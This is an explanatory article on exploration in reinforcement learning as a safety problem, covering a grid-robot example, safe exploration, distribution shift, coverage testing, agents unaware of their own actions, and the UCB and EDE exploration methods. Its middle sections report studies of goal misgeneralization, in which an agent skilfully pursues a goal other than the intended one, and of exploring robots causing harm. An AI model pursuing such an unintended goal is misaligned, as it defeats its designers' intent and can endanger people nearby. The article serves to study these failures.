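# Exploration in reinforcement learning as a safety concern: unknown actions and changing environments

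## What a learning agent knows about its actions, and why that matters for safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. The agent is not told which action is right. It collects reward by repeating actions that have worked, but it must sometimes try others to find out what works. Engineers have used the method for game-playing programs, robots, industrial controllers and, more recently, language models.

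Exploration means taking actions to learn what they do, while giving up some immediate reward. It is a safety concern because an action whose effect the agent does not know may do damage. Exploring too little is also a concern, because an agent can perform well while its surroundings stay the same, then fail when they change and require an action it never learned to use.

### States, actions and values

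Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

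In a simple example, a robot starts at the left end of the lower row of a grid with two rows of four cells. Its charger is at the right end of the same row. The robot can move left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Each move gives a reward of −1. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). An open stairwell is just left of the starting cell, and a fall ends the episode with a reward of −100. The best route is three moves to the right, for a total of 10 − 3 = 7.

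The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the robot moves as well as possible afterwards, then at the starting cell "right" is worth 7, "down" is worth 6 because the robot hits the wall and wastes one move, "up" is worth 5, and "left" is worth −100.

The robot does not begin with these numbers. It keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action and corrects the estimate after each move. In Q-learning, a standard method, the correction is

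$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, $\alpha$ a step size between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards (here 1, so no discount). The estimate moves part of the way towards the reward received plus the best value that the table currently holds for the next state. What the agent "knows" about its actions is just this table, or in larger problems the neural network that stands in for it. A pair that the agent never tries never gets a correction of its own.

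Suppose an engineer first drives the robot along the lower row until the estimates on that route are accurate, while all the others stay at their initial 0. If the robot then always takes the action with the highest estimate, which researchers call exploiting, it moves right every time and scores 7, the maximum. It has tried only 3 of the 28 state–action pairs (seven cells in which it can act, with four moves in each). Its coverage, meaning how much of the space of pairs it has tried and how often, is very poor, but the score doesn't show this.

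Then somebody leaves a crate on the second cell of the lower row. With learning off, the robot pushes against the crate forever. With learning on and $\alpha = 0.5$, each bump lowers the estimate for "right" by half a point, so the estimate falls from 7 to 0 after 14 bumps. All four moves then have an estimate of 0, including the one that leads down the stairs.

The simplest way to make an agent explore is the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the robot at its starting cell goes up about once in 40 visits, and left just as often.

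### Three ways of not knowing, and one way of wanting the wrong thing

**The agent does not know that an action exists.** Suppose the robot has an arm that could shift the crate, but nobody put using the arm on the robot's list of moves. Using the arm belongs to the robot's action set, which is everything it can in fact do, but the table has no entry for it, not even a 0. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) point out in *MDPs with Unawareness* that the standard decision process assumes the decision maker knows all the states and actions, which is often false. Someone playing a video game, for example, may be unaware of some of the moves the game allows. They call this unawareness, and their model adds a special "explore" action that may reveal new actions. An ε-greedy rule can't discover the missing action because it chooses only from actions already on the list.

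**The agent knows the action but not what it does in some states.** The agent has an entry for "up" at the starting cell, even though it has never tried moving up there. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* points out that an agent has good estimates only for the states and actions it has tried many times, and that simple rules such as ε-greedy do not distinguish a well-tested estimate from a guess, so they treat a 0 after five hundred trials the same as a 0 after none. One remedy is to store a count $N[s,a]$ of how often the agent has taken each action in each state. This count measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as the agent gathers more.

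**The action set has changed.** The motor that drives the robot to the right burns out, or a technician fits the arm after training has ended. The estimates were correct when the robot learned them. Here a visit count can actively mislead: the value of 7 for "right" rests on a great many trials, all of them with a motor that has since failed. (The crate is a close relative. It leaves the list of moves alone and changes the transition function, but it too turns a well-tested number into a wrong one.)

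A robot in any of these three conditions may still have the right goal. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, an agent learns the wrong goal from training. Suppose the robot has a camera and has driven over every cell many times, always with the charger at the right end. Someone moves the charger to the upper row, and the robot drives smoothly to the empty right end and stops. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the agent have the capabilities it would need for the intended goal in the new setting, and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. The first requirement excludes a robot that fails because it does not know how to get to the charger.

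*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also distinguishes acting incompetently in new conditions from competently advancing an unintended goal. As an example of the second, it gives an agent that kept collecting keys at test time when most of the keys had no boxes left to open. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Showing a robot its arm, letting it test the upper row, or telling it about the dead motor should improve its performance. But if the robot's goal is to reach the right-hand end of the row, the same lessons give it a better route to the wrong place. The paper makes this argument about agents that plan with a learned model of the world. A more accurate model would probably reduce incompetence, but it could make an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal if the learned reward is biased.

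Ignorance and wrong goals are harder to distinguish by their causes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces wrong goals to training environments in which some feature coincides with the reward but stops doing so elsewhere, as "right-hand end" coincided with "charger". Narrow training can therefore produce ignorance, a wrong goal, or both, and a single failed test will often not show which. The same paper suggests that wrong goals might be more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. That seems plausible for very capable agents, but a robot that does not know where the stairs are is still a safety concern.

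### Harm from trying, and harm from not having tried

Over 100 visits to the starting cell, the ε-greedy robot has a 92 per cent chance of going up at least once, which is how it begins to learn about the detour it will need when the crate arrives. It has the same chance of falling down the stairs at least once. A designer can lower ε to make falls less likely, but the robot will then fill in the table more slowly and leave more of it blank.

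A penalty can discourage a harmful action only after the agent has tried it. *13.10 Social Impact*, another section of the same textbook, gives the example of a robot that delivers coffee. The best way to deliver it may be perfectly safe, but while the robot is still exploring, it may throw the coffee or hit someone before it receives any negative reward. Under the ε-greedy rule, the robot can also fall again after being penalized for a fall. The rule treats all actions other than the current best alike, so the robot keeps choosing the stairs once in 40 visits, however bad the estimate has become. This is the reason for safe exploration, which means learning by trial while keeping the chance or amount of harm within a stated limit.

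Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it now meets. The crate is a small example. Poor coverage makes shift more dangerous, but that danger isn't immediately visible the way a fall is. Designers under pressure would therefore probably try to reduce falls first.

### Two entries on one list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists both worries among five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed machine-learning systems. Side effects and reward hacking arise from a wrong objective, and scalable oversight from an objective that is impractical to check often. The problems of safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift can arise even when the objective is right. In those cases the agent would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, and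 the trouble comes from too little data, badly chosen data or a model that is not expressive enough.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. The exploration problem is how to let the robot experiment with ways of mopping without letting it try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The distributional shift problem arises when the robot's environment differs from the one it learned in. For example, it might use harsh materials in an office because they worked on a factory floor, or meet an office pet for the first time and wash it with soap.

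Amodei and colleagues observed that neither ε-greedy nor R-max, which treats unexplored actions optimistically, tries to avoid danger. The same is true in the grid if every entry starts at 10, more than any action is really worth. The value of each move the robot tries then drops below the values of the moves it has not tried, so it goes down the stairs by its fourth choice at the starting cell at the latest. Amodei and colleagues also thought that exploration that follows one coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random moves. They noted that engineers often hard-code the avoidance of known catastrophes, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list what might go wrong, which they probably cannot do for something like a power grid.

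*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats confident error as the main concern when a model learns from one distribution, $p_0$, and then has to work on another, $p^*$. The paper's two requirements are that the model often performs well on $p^*$ and that it can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

The paper discusses the two problems in separate sections, but at least one remedy for the first seems likely to worsen the second. Amodei and colleagues suggested that demonstrations of near-optimal behaviour might replace much or even all of an agent's exploration. The engineer did roughly this by driving the robot along the lower row. The robot never fell, but 25 of the 28 entries stayed blank.

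The two problems occur together when a policy first runs in a new environment, before it has adapted. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) addresses this first run and treats both problems as relevant to it. Earlier work on policy transfer typically tried to reduce the number of samples an agent needs in the new environment, without considering whether the first run was safe. The 2016 list has remained in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of its definitions with real-world cases to look for what they leave out. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) linked specific causes of distribution shift to specific safety problems and argued that some methods from each field can be used in the other.

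### The lava and the island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned both problems into small environments that anyone could run. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which the agent has four moves and at most 100 steps. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Each environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers want. In the two environments relevant here, this function is identical to the reward, so a failure cannot come from a badly written reward.

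Lava world tests how an agent handles distribution shift. In training, the agent learns to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over a lava lake, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The agent trains on only one layout, because after training on many, it would hardly find the test layout new. Leike and colleagues envisioned two ways to pass. The agent could sense the lava as it moves and steer around it, or it could learn in training to stay as far from the lava as possible, so that a small shift does no harm.

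The island navigation environment tests whether an agent explores safely. The agent is a robot that is not waterproof and has to cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, which it should keep above zero both during and after learning.

The researchers trained two algorithms that use neural networks in place of a table. Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, and its ε fell from 1.0 (every move random) to 0.01 over 900,000 steps. A2C adjusts its policy directly and explores because that policy stays partly random. Each algorithm ran for a million steps from 20 random starting points. The researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was prone to entropy collapse, in which a policy concentrates its probability on a few choices early in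 training.

In the lava test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points per episode and A2C −78.5. An episode that reaches the goal scores 50 minus the number of steps taken, and one spent entirely against a wall scores −100, so these averages suggest that the agents failed most of the time. They behaved erratically, sometimes running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall until the episode ended. This looks much more like incompetence than skilful pursuit of some other goal. On the island, both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times. Both ignored the distance reading because they had no mechanism for using it.

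These results are from 2017, for two unmodified algorithms with small networks, and they don't show what current systems can do. Leike and colleagues offered the grids as minimal checks, since an algorithm that is unsafe in them is unlikely to be safe in harder environments. Passing them is little evidence that an algorithm is safe.

In the lava experiment, Rainbow trained for a million steps, many of them random, in a grid of at most 100 cells, so it probably tried every useful move in the training layout many times. Moving the bridge still created a new state, and more exploration of the old layout would not have prepared the agent for it.

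Leike and colleagues concluded that badly specified rewards deserve more attention than robustness problems such as these. They argued that an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to become more robust but none to correct a faulty reward. This seems right for an agent that can keep learning. It is less convincing where the first mistake destroys the robot, or where the designers switch learning off before deployment, because the agent can then no longer learn to be more robust.

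## Finding out which actions the agent does not know

### Counting what the agent has tried

To find the gaps in an agent's knowledge, an engineer can start with the visit counts $N(s,a)$ from training. The engineer logs every state-action pair as it occurs, then lists those with a count of zero or below some threshold. For the robot that learned only the lower row of its grid, the list contains the 25 pairs it never tried, including the move that leads down the stairs. The shortest detour around a crate on the second cell takes five moves, at least four of which are also on the list.

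The robot's training score depends only on the pairs it visits. Adding a second charger or a second stairwell to the upper row would leave the score at 7. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) makes a similar point about agents that use neural networks. It divides states into three groups: those the agent visits under its own policy, those it would reach only under another policy, and valid states that no policy can reach from the usual start. A test in the training environment covers only the first group, and the paper treats success there as the weakest form of generalization.

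Their example is Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns reward for moving along each line segment of a grid for the first time. They trained an agent from a fixed starting position, then filled in one segment before play began. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level as before, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

Visit counts require training logs, which an outside evaluator may not have. Witty and colleagues suggest ways to put the agent in unfamiliar states without those logs, either by making it take a few random actions in the middle of an episode or by starting it from a position that a human player or another agent reached. If the agent then does badly, the test has revealed a gap in what the agent knows, but good performance is harder to interpret because the agent may have visited that state in training.

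How many tries are enough depends on how random the environment is. If "up" always has the same effect, one try is enough. If the floor is slippery and the robot slides towards the stairs on 5 per cent of its moves, there is a 60 per cent chance that it won't slide in ten tries, and it needs 59 tries for a 95 per cent chance of sliding at least once. Thresholds that support a mathematical proof are far higher than an engineer could use. R-MAX, the optimistic algorithm that Amodei and colleagues mentioned, counts a pair as known only after a fixed number of tries. For a problem with ten states, rewards of at most 1, an allowed loss of 0.1 and policies that need ten steps to reach their usual average reward, the formula that Halpern and colleagues quote for R-MAX gives 64 billion tries per pair.

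A robot with real sensors rarely meets the same state twice, so the engineer must group states before counting. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which presents the testing tool CureFuzz, divides each dimension of the state into 5, 10 or 100 bins. With four dimensions, that makes 625, 10,000 or 100 million cells, so coverage for the same log can be high or almost zero. Coverage also depends on which states and actions are counted as possible. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes measures that take these ranges from what the agent explored in training, so a state-action pair outside them would not be counted as missing. Counts also leave out what a neural network can generalize from similar states, which engineers can partly estimate by measuring how much the networks in an ensemble disagree.

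Better coverage does not necessarily expose more faults. In 2022, Pang and colleagues presented MDPFuzz, a tool that steers tests of a policy towards outcomes that earlier tests rarely produced. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) compared it with a version without this guidance, and the simpler version did better in most cases. The study measured coverage in testing, not training, but it is a reason to treat a list of untried pairs as places to look rather than as a safety score.

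### Actions that are missing from the list

Suppose the robot then tries all 28 pairs, so its measured coverage is 100 per cent. If it also has the unlisted arm, and the arm works in every cell, there are actually 35 pairs and its true coverage is 80 per cent, but the log has no rows for the other seven pairs.

Unknown states are easier to deal with, because the agent discovers one by arriving in it. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that gives each newly found state the average of its estimates for the states it already knows. Their guarantee relies on a "homeland" condition, under which an unknown state is very probably worth no more than this average. They say earlier work had not addressed this scenario, although R-MAX already allowed for the discovery of new states. Their agent's set of actions is fixed,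 so the method would not find the robot's arm.

Halpern and colleagues model an agent that knows its list of actions may be incomplete, since an agent that doesn't suspect this won't look for new ones. In any state, the agent can take the explore action, $a_0$, instead of an action it already knows. Exploring leaves the state unchanged and may have a drawback, such as the time a chess player loses by thinking without finding a new move. With some probability, it reveals a new action, whose effects the agent must then learn in the usual way.

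That probability is $D(j,t)$, the chance that the next attempt succeeds when $j$ actions remain undiscovered in the state and the previous $t-1$ attempts have failed. It may rise with $t$, as when someone looking for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check, or fall, as when a mathematician searching for a proof grows discouraged. It stays constant if the agent tests possible actions at random from a fixed set. Under the model's assumptions, a discovery is at least as likely when more actions are missing, so the hardest case is a single missing action, where the chance of success is $D(1,t)$.

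### When searching is enough

The agent still lacks the action after $T$ attempts only if every one of them failed. The chance of that is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-D(1,t)\bigr)\;\le\; e^{-\Psi(T)}, \qquad \Psi(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(1,t).$$

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) uses $\Psi$ for this running total and restates three theorems from the earlier paper in terms of it. In these theorems, "near-optimal" means within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the best achievable average reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

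- If every $D(1,t)$ is below 1 and $\Psi(T)$ stays finite however large $T$ becomes, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.
- If $\Psi(T)$ grows without limit, an algorithm called URMAX learns near-optimal behaviour.
- Learning is possible in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of the precision required) if and only if $\Psi(T)\ge m_1\ln T+m_2$ for some constants, with $m_1$ positive.

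The logarithm matters because of the inequality above. Reaching $\Psi(T) = \ln(1/\delta)$ is enough to bring the chance of a miss below $\delta$. If $\Psi(T) = m\ln T$, this takes $(1/\delta)^{1/m}$ attempts, which is a fixed power of $1/\delta$. If $\Psi(T)$ grows more slowly than $\ln T$, the number of attempts can become exponential in $1/\delta$.

Here are four discovery probabilities and what each means for an agent with one action left to find:

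| $D(1,t)$ | Growth of $\Psi(T)$ | Chance of success within 99 attempts | Attempts needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | stops at about 0.64 | 49.5% | no number is enough |
| $1/((t+1)\ln(t+1))$ | like $\ln\ln T$ | about 95% | more than 10 billion |
| $1/(t+1)$ | like $\ln T$ | 99% | 99 |
| 0.05 | $0.05\,T$ | 99.4% | 90 |

If the probability of finding the unknown action on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, the probability of not having found it after $T$ attempts is $(T+2)/(2(T+1))$. This falls towards 1/2 as $T$ grows, so an agent that searches forever still has a 1/2 probability of never finding the action. Halpern and colleagues show that it doesn't help the agent to know that exactly one action is unknown and what reward it gives. If the known action gives reward $r_1$ and the unknown one gives $r_2$, no algorithm can have an expected reward above the midpoint between them.

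If the probability of discovery on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the chance that all $T$ attempts miss is $1/(T+1)$, which falls to 1 per cent after 99 attempts. If the probability is a constant 0.05, the chance is $0.95^T$, which drops below 1 per cent at the 90th attempt. The two cases need similar numbers of attempts for a 99 per cent chance of discovery, but for 99.9 per cent the first needs 999 and the second 135.

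In the remaining row, nine attempts find the action with 90 per cent probability, but reaching 99 per cent takes more than ten billion attempts. This is awkward for an engineer, because the 90 per cent figure makes the search method look excellent.

URMAX extends the optimism of R-MAX to the explore action by initially assigning the highest possible reward to exploring in each state. After $K_0$ failed attempts in a state, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent stops exploring there. $K_0$ is the smallest number of attempts for which $\Psi$ reaches $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is an upper limit on the number of states. For the robot's seven cells and $\delta=0.05$, $\Psi$ has to reach 6.3. This takes 127 attempts per cell if $D$ is always 0.05, and about 850 if $D$ is $1/(t+1)$. If $D$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, $\Psi$ never reaches 0.65, so there is no stopping point.

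The designer has to supply $D$, but not the number of states or actions. The algorithm starts with small guesses for these numbers, restarts with larger ones when it discovers more states or actions, and keeps raising its guesses forever. Its behaviour eventually becomes near-optimal, but an observer cannot tell when.

### A humanoid robot learns to walk

Rong and colleagues applied URMAX to a simulated DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, 5 metres away, using any gait it could find. An action was a sequence of four sets of joint positions and lasted about half a second. With two settings for each of six important leg joints, there were 16.8 million possible actions, and with three settings there were 282 billion. Most of these actions made the robot fall over. Rong and colleagues called an action useful if it moved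 the robot without a fall, and treated the robot as unaware of a useful action until the robot had found it.

Testing these actions at random gives a constant $D$, so the theorems guarantee success in polynomial time, but that time grows with the number of possible actions. At half a second per test, the agent would need about 20,000 years to have a 99 per cent chance of finding one particular action among 282 billion. But the robot didn't need any particular action. In 24 hours it found 131 useful actions with two joint settings and 89 with three, and in both cases it combined them into several stable gaits.

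A human expert improved the search by giving the robot hints beforehand. The hints included a rough sequence of movements that resembled human walking, a ready-made action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. With these, the robot found 180 useful actions in 24 hours, even though finer settings for the ankles had enlarged the set of possible actions to 6.6 trillion. When the expert gave bad hints, the robot did worse than with none. According to the theory, if a teacher keeps $D$ above some fixed minimum, the learning time depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of possible ones, which could explain why a good teacher helps.

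The best gait moved the robot backwards at 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for this robot. The direction somewhat surprised the researchers, which suggests that a designer listing the actions by hand might have left this gait out. Random sequences of actions produced no stable gait in 24 hours. A simpler search that repeated each useful action produced one that moved at 0.0058 metres per second.

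Rong and colleagues ran only one trial for each condition, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also claim that finer joint settings led to more useful actions, but their table shows fewer. Their results are better evidence that the method can work than of how well it works.

The experiment was safe because it took place in simulation, where falls do no harm. In the theory, the explore action is harmless by definition, since it leaves the state unchanged. A physical robot that looked for useful actions in this way would fall often.

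### Learning of an action from an expert

Someone who understands the task may be able to tell the agent what it is missing. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) introduced an agent that learns of unforeseen possibilities by communicating with an expert as well as by exploring. The paper notes that these discoveries can quickly enlarge a problem, since one new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states.

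Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, set out when the expert should give advice. The expert watches the agent and stays silent until the agent's average loss exceeds a set tolerance or an episode has gone on too long. Then, if some time has passed since the last advice and a better action was available in the last step, the expert tells the agent what that action was. If the action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list and starts learning what it does.

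Advice can also expose a missing variable. Suppose the expert prefers one action on Monday and another on Tuesday, in states that look the same to the agent. The agent infers that it is overlooking something and asks what differed between the two days. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run loss falls to the expert's tolerance or below if the expert understands the whole task and never errs or lies.

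They tested this on a robot that fetches coffee. The robot initially knew only one of its four actions, moving. It learned about the others from the expert and converged on the best policy. With a more tolerant expert, it typically learned to buy and deliver the coffee but never found out that it could take an umbrella. This made little difference to its reward, because getting wet carried only a small penalty. In a larger factory production task with 774,144 state–action pairs, the agent initially knew 4 of 14 actions and again converged on the best policy.

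The umbrella example shows a weakness of the method when conditions will change. The expert gives advice when the agent is currently losing too much reward, so it has little reason to mention an action that is nearly worthless now but essential after a change. Lowering the tolerance for lost reward would add only actions that already help. The advice also comes after the mistake, which is too late if the mistake is irreversible. A mentor who chooses the action in advance can prevent the mistake.

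### What an evaluator can infer when the discovery probability is unknown

Halpern and colleagues describe $D$ as the agent's subjective probability, and in most real cases an evaluator would have to guess it. The guess greatly affects what the evaluator can conclude from a failed search. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the robot has one undiscovered action or none, and then 99 attempts find nothing. If $D$ is $1/(t+1)$, the probability that an action remains undiscovered falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. If $D$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, it falls only to about 34 per cent. The evaluator cannot use the record of the search to choose between these formulas, because it is the same in both cases.

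An agent can have more trouble finding missing actions if it does not know how many there are. Halpern and colleagues drop their usual assumption and construct a family of problems in which a discovery becomes less likely as the number of missing actions rises. If the agent knows an upper limit on that number, it can find all the actions in polynomial time. If it knows no limit, then however long it has searched without success, the family includes a problem in which it would have found nothing with at least 90 per cent probability and is earning at most a tenth of the best reward.

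The decision to keep searching also depends on a guess. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes agents that suspect their own unawareness. Such an agent gives each action a probability of revealing something unforeseen and puts a value on that discovery. Suppose one action is worth 7, and another has a 10 per cent chance of revealing something new and is worth 5 if it doesn't. If the agent values a discovery at 30, the second action is worth $0.1\times30+0.9\times5=7.5$, so the agent tries it. If the agent values a discovery at 20, the second action is worth only 6.5, so the agent chooses the first. There is no obvious way to check the probability or the value before the discovery.

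When the possible actions form a finite set that engineers can list, such as all the combinations of a robot's joint settings, an evaluator can calculate how many random tests are needed to find a given action. Each test finds that action with a probability of one divided by the size of the set. The evaluator can then also see when the number of tests is impractical, as it was for one particular action among 282 billion.

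Where no such set exists, no number of failed attempts to discover a new action proves that the list is complete. The infinite sums in the theorems don't help much either, because any real search stops after finitely many attempts, and these do not determine how $D$ behaves later. Engineers could remove some known actions from the agent's list and count how many attempts it takes to find them again. This would give an estimate of $D$ for similar actions, but actions that no engineer has thought of are probably harder to find.

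## Exploring widely in training to prepare for unfamiliar conditions

An engineer who finds gaps in an agent's coverage can fill some of them by making the agent explore more widely in training. To measure how much this helps, researchers switch learning off and test the agent in unfamiliar conditions, so that the score depends only on what it learned beforehand. They often use a contextual Markov decision process, a family of related environments, with some used for training and others kept for testing. The environments may differ in where the agent starts, how its actions work or what earns reward.

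### One grid, two starting points

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) gives a small example. The environment is a 5-by-5 grid with the goal at (4,0). Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Every other move gives −0.04, and an episode stops after 250 moves. In training, the agent always starts at (0,0), four moves from the goal along the edge of the grid. In the test, it starts at (0,4), and nothing else changes.

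The best route from the test start takes eight moves and gives a return of 2 − 7 × 0.04 = 1.72. An agent that never arrives gets 250 × −0.04 = −10. No return falls between −10 and about 1, because with learning off, the agent always makes the same move in a given cell (leaving aside ties between estimates). If it revisits a cell, it therefore repeats the same loop until time runs out. An agent that arrives has visited no cell twice, so it has made at most 24 moves and its return is at least 1.08.

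A gap in coverage can therefore cause complete failure. If the agent's highest estimate at (0,4) is for a move into the wall, it stays in the corner for all 250 moves. If one agent in ten does this, the average return drops from 1.72 to about 0.55. As with the robot and its lower row, the training score doesn't show the problem.

Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring, both with ordinary Q-learning and a table of values. The first was the ε-greedy rule, under which an agent that has come to prefer the direct route leaves it only by random moves. With ε = 0.1, its chance of making four random moves in a row towards the far corner is 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million. With ε = 0.9, the chance is about one in 390.

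The second was a rule based on the upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the estimate of each action according to how seldom the agent has tried it:

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\left[\,Q(s,a')+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(s,a')}}\,\right]$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a')$ is the visit count for that state and action, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. An action with a count of zero has an infinite bonus, so the agent tries it first. After that, the bonus shrinks each time the agent takes the action and grows slowly when it doesn't.

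The researchers tried ten values of ε and ten of $c$, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each. Both rules soon led to the best possible return from the training start. From the test start, ε-greedy had the worst average return and the widest spread between runs, even at its best setting of ε = 0.9. At its best setting of $c$ = 45, UCB reliably found the best route, and its final return hardly varied between runs.

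A value of 45 is very large for this grid. After 10,000 steps, an action that the agent has taken 100 times in a state still has a bonus of almost 14, while no action is worth more than 2. For most of training, the agent therefore took whichever action it had tried least, which is fine in a grid where nothing can go wrong. It used its estimates properly only when the researchers evaluated it.

Under UCB, the robot beside the stairwell is certain to fall once, as it was with optimistic starting estimates. If that fall sets the estimate for "left" at −100, then with $c$ = 45 the robot falls again within the next few thousand steps, but not a third time until it has taken at least 80,000 steps. The ε-greedy robot keeps falling about once in 40 visits, so UCB is safer once the agent has experienced the danger.

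Jiang and colleagues chose the best settings using the test return, which an engineer preparing for an unknown change can't do. This matters less for UCB than for ε-greedy, because UCB's results varied little with $c$, while ε-greedy's depended heavily on ε.

Another experiment changed the effects of actions between training and testing. The agent trained on a 7 by 7 grid in still air, and in the test a gust of wind moved it two cells sideways with a probability of 40 per cent. All methods did worse than before and their results varied more, but the ranking was similar. Wide exploration helps because the wind pushes the agent into cells that the best training route avoids, and an agent that has explored those cells has learned how to get back.

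The paper cites a result on Q-learning that gives a theoretical reason. The number of steps needed for accurate estimates everywhere is inversely proportional to $\mu_{\min}$, the share of steps that go to the least-visited state–action pair. The grid has 96 state–action pairs (24 cells where the agent can act, with four moves in each), so $\mu_{\min}$ is at most 1/96. If the rarest pair gets only one step in 9,600 under some exploration rule, training may take 100 times as long as it would at 1/96.

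### Exploration when there are too many states to count

Images almost never repeat, so for image inputs Jiang and colleagues' method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), replaces the visit count with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Uncertainty that more data would reduce is hard to separate from uncertainty that no amount of data removes. In a contextual Markov decision process, two environments can look identical in a given state even though only one has a large reward nearby. The value of that state stays uncertain however often the agent visits it. An agent that seeks out every kind of uncertainty would keep returning there and learn nothing.

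EDE uses a neural network with several output heads, five in the main experiments. For each action, each head predicts a whole distribution of possible returns, in the form of 200 quantiles (points that divide the distribution into equal shares). Let $\theta_{ij}$ be quantile $j$ according to head $i$, let $\bar\theta_j$ be the average of quantile $j$ over all $M$ heads, and let $Q$ be the average over all $N$ quantiles as well. Then

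$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j)^2,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(\bar\theta_j-Q)^2.$$

The first quantity, the disagreement between heads, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second, the spread of returns that the heads agree on, estimates the irreducible part. Suppose two heads each predict two quantiles of the return, and the average of all four predictions is 5. If each head predicts 0 and 10, the epistemic part is 0 and the irreducible part is 25, so the agent has nothing to gain from another visit. If one head predicts 0 and 0 while the other predicts 10 and 10, the epistemic part is 25 and the irreducible part is 0, so the agent should visit again.

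The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q+\varphi\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$, as in UCB. EDE also runs many copies of the agent in parallel, each with a different weight on the uncertainty. In the published settings for 64 copies, the weights range from about 0.5 to 18. Some copies therefore continue exploring after the others have settled on a good policy, which keeps the training data varied and makes the network less likely to forget rarely visited states.

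The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, and the researchers tested them on the full range of levels. Compared with the same kind of value-distribution learner under ε-greedy, EDE had almost three times the median score. Against proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts the policy directly, the results for single games were very uneven:

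| Game | EDE, training levels | EDE, test levels | PPO, training levels | PPO, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 27.5 | 22.1 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Dodgeball | 15.9 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Heist | 7.2 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Miner | 1.1 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 8.4 |

EDE's average test score was higher than PPO's in eight of the 16 games and lower in the other eight, though some differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers had tuned EDE only on BigFish, so that result probably overstates its performance. EDE hardly learned Miner. It learned Heist's training levels as well as PPO did but lost most of its score on new ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that Heist, Miner, Maze and Chaser all need long-range planning, which methods based on action values still handle badly.

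Comparisons with other exploration methods support separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Two ensemble methods that explore according to total uncertainty did worse than the plain deep Q-network (DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network), although both ensemble methods are competitive on standard Atari games, where the agent trains and plays in the same environment. However, EDE with five heads ran about 2.4 times slower than the learner it builds on.

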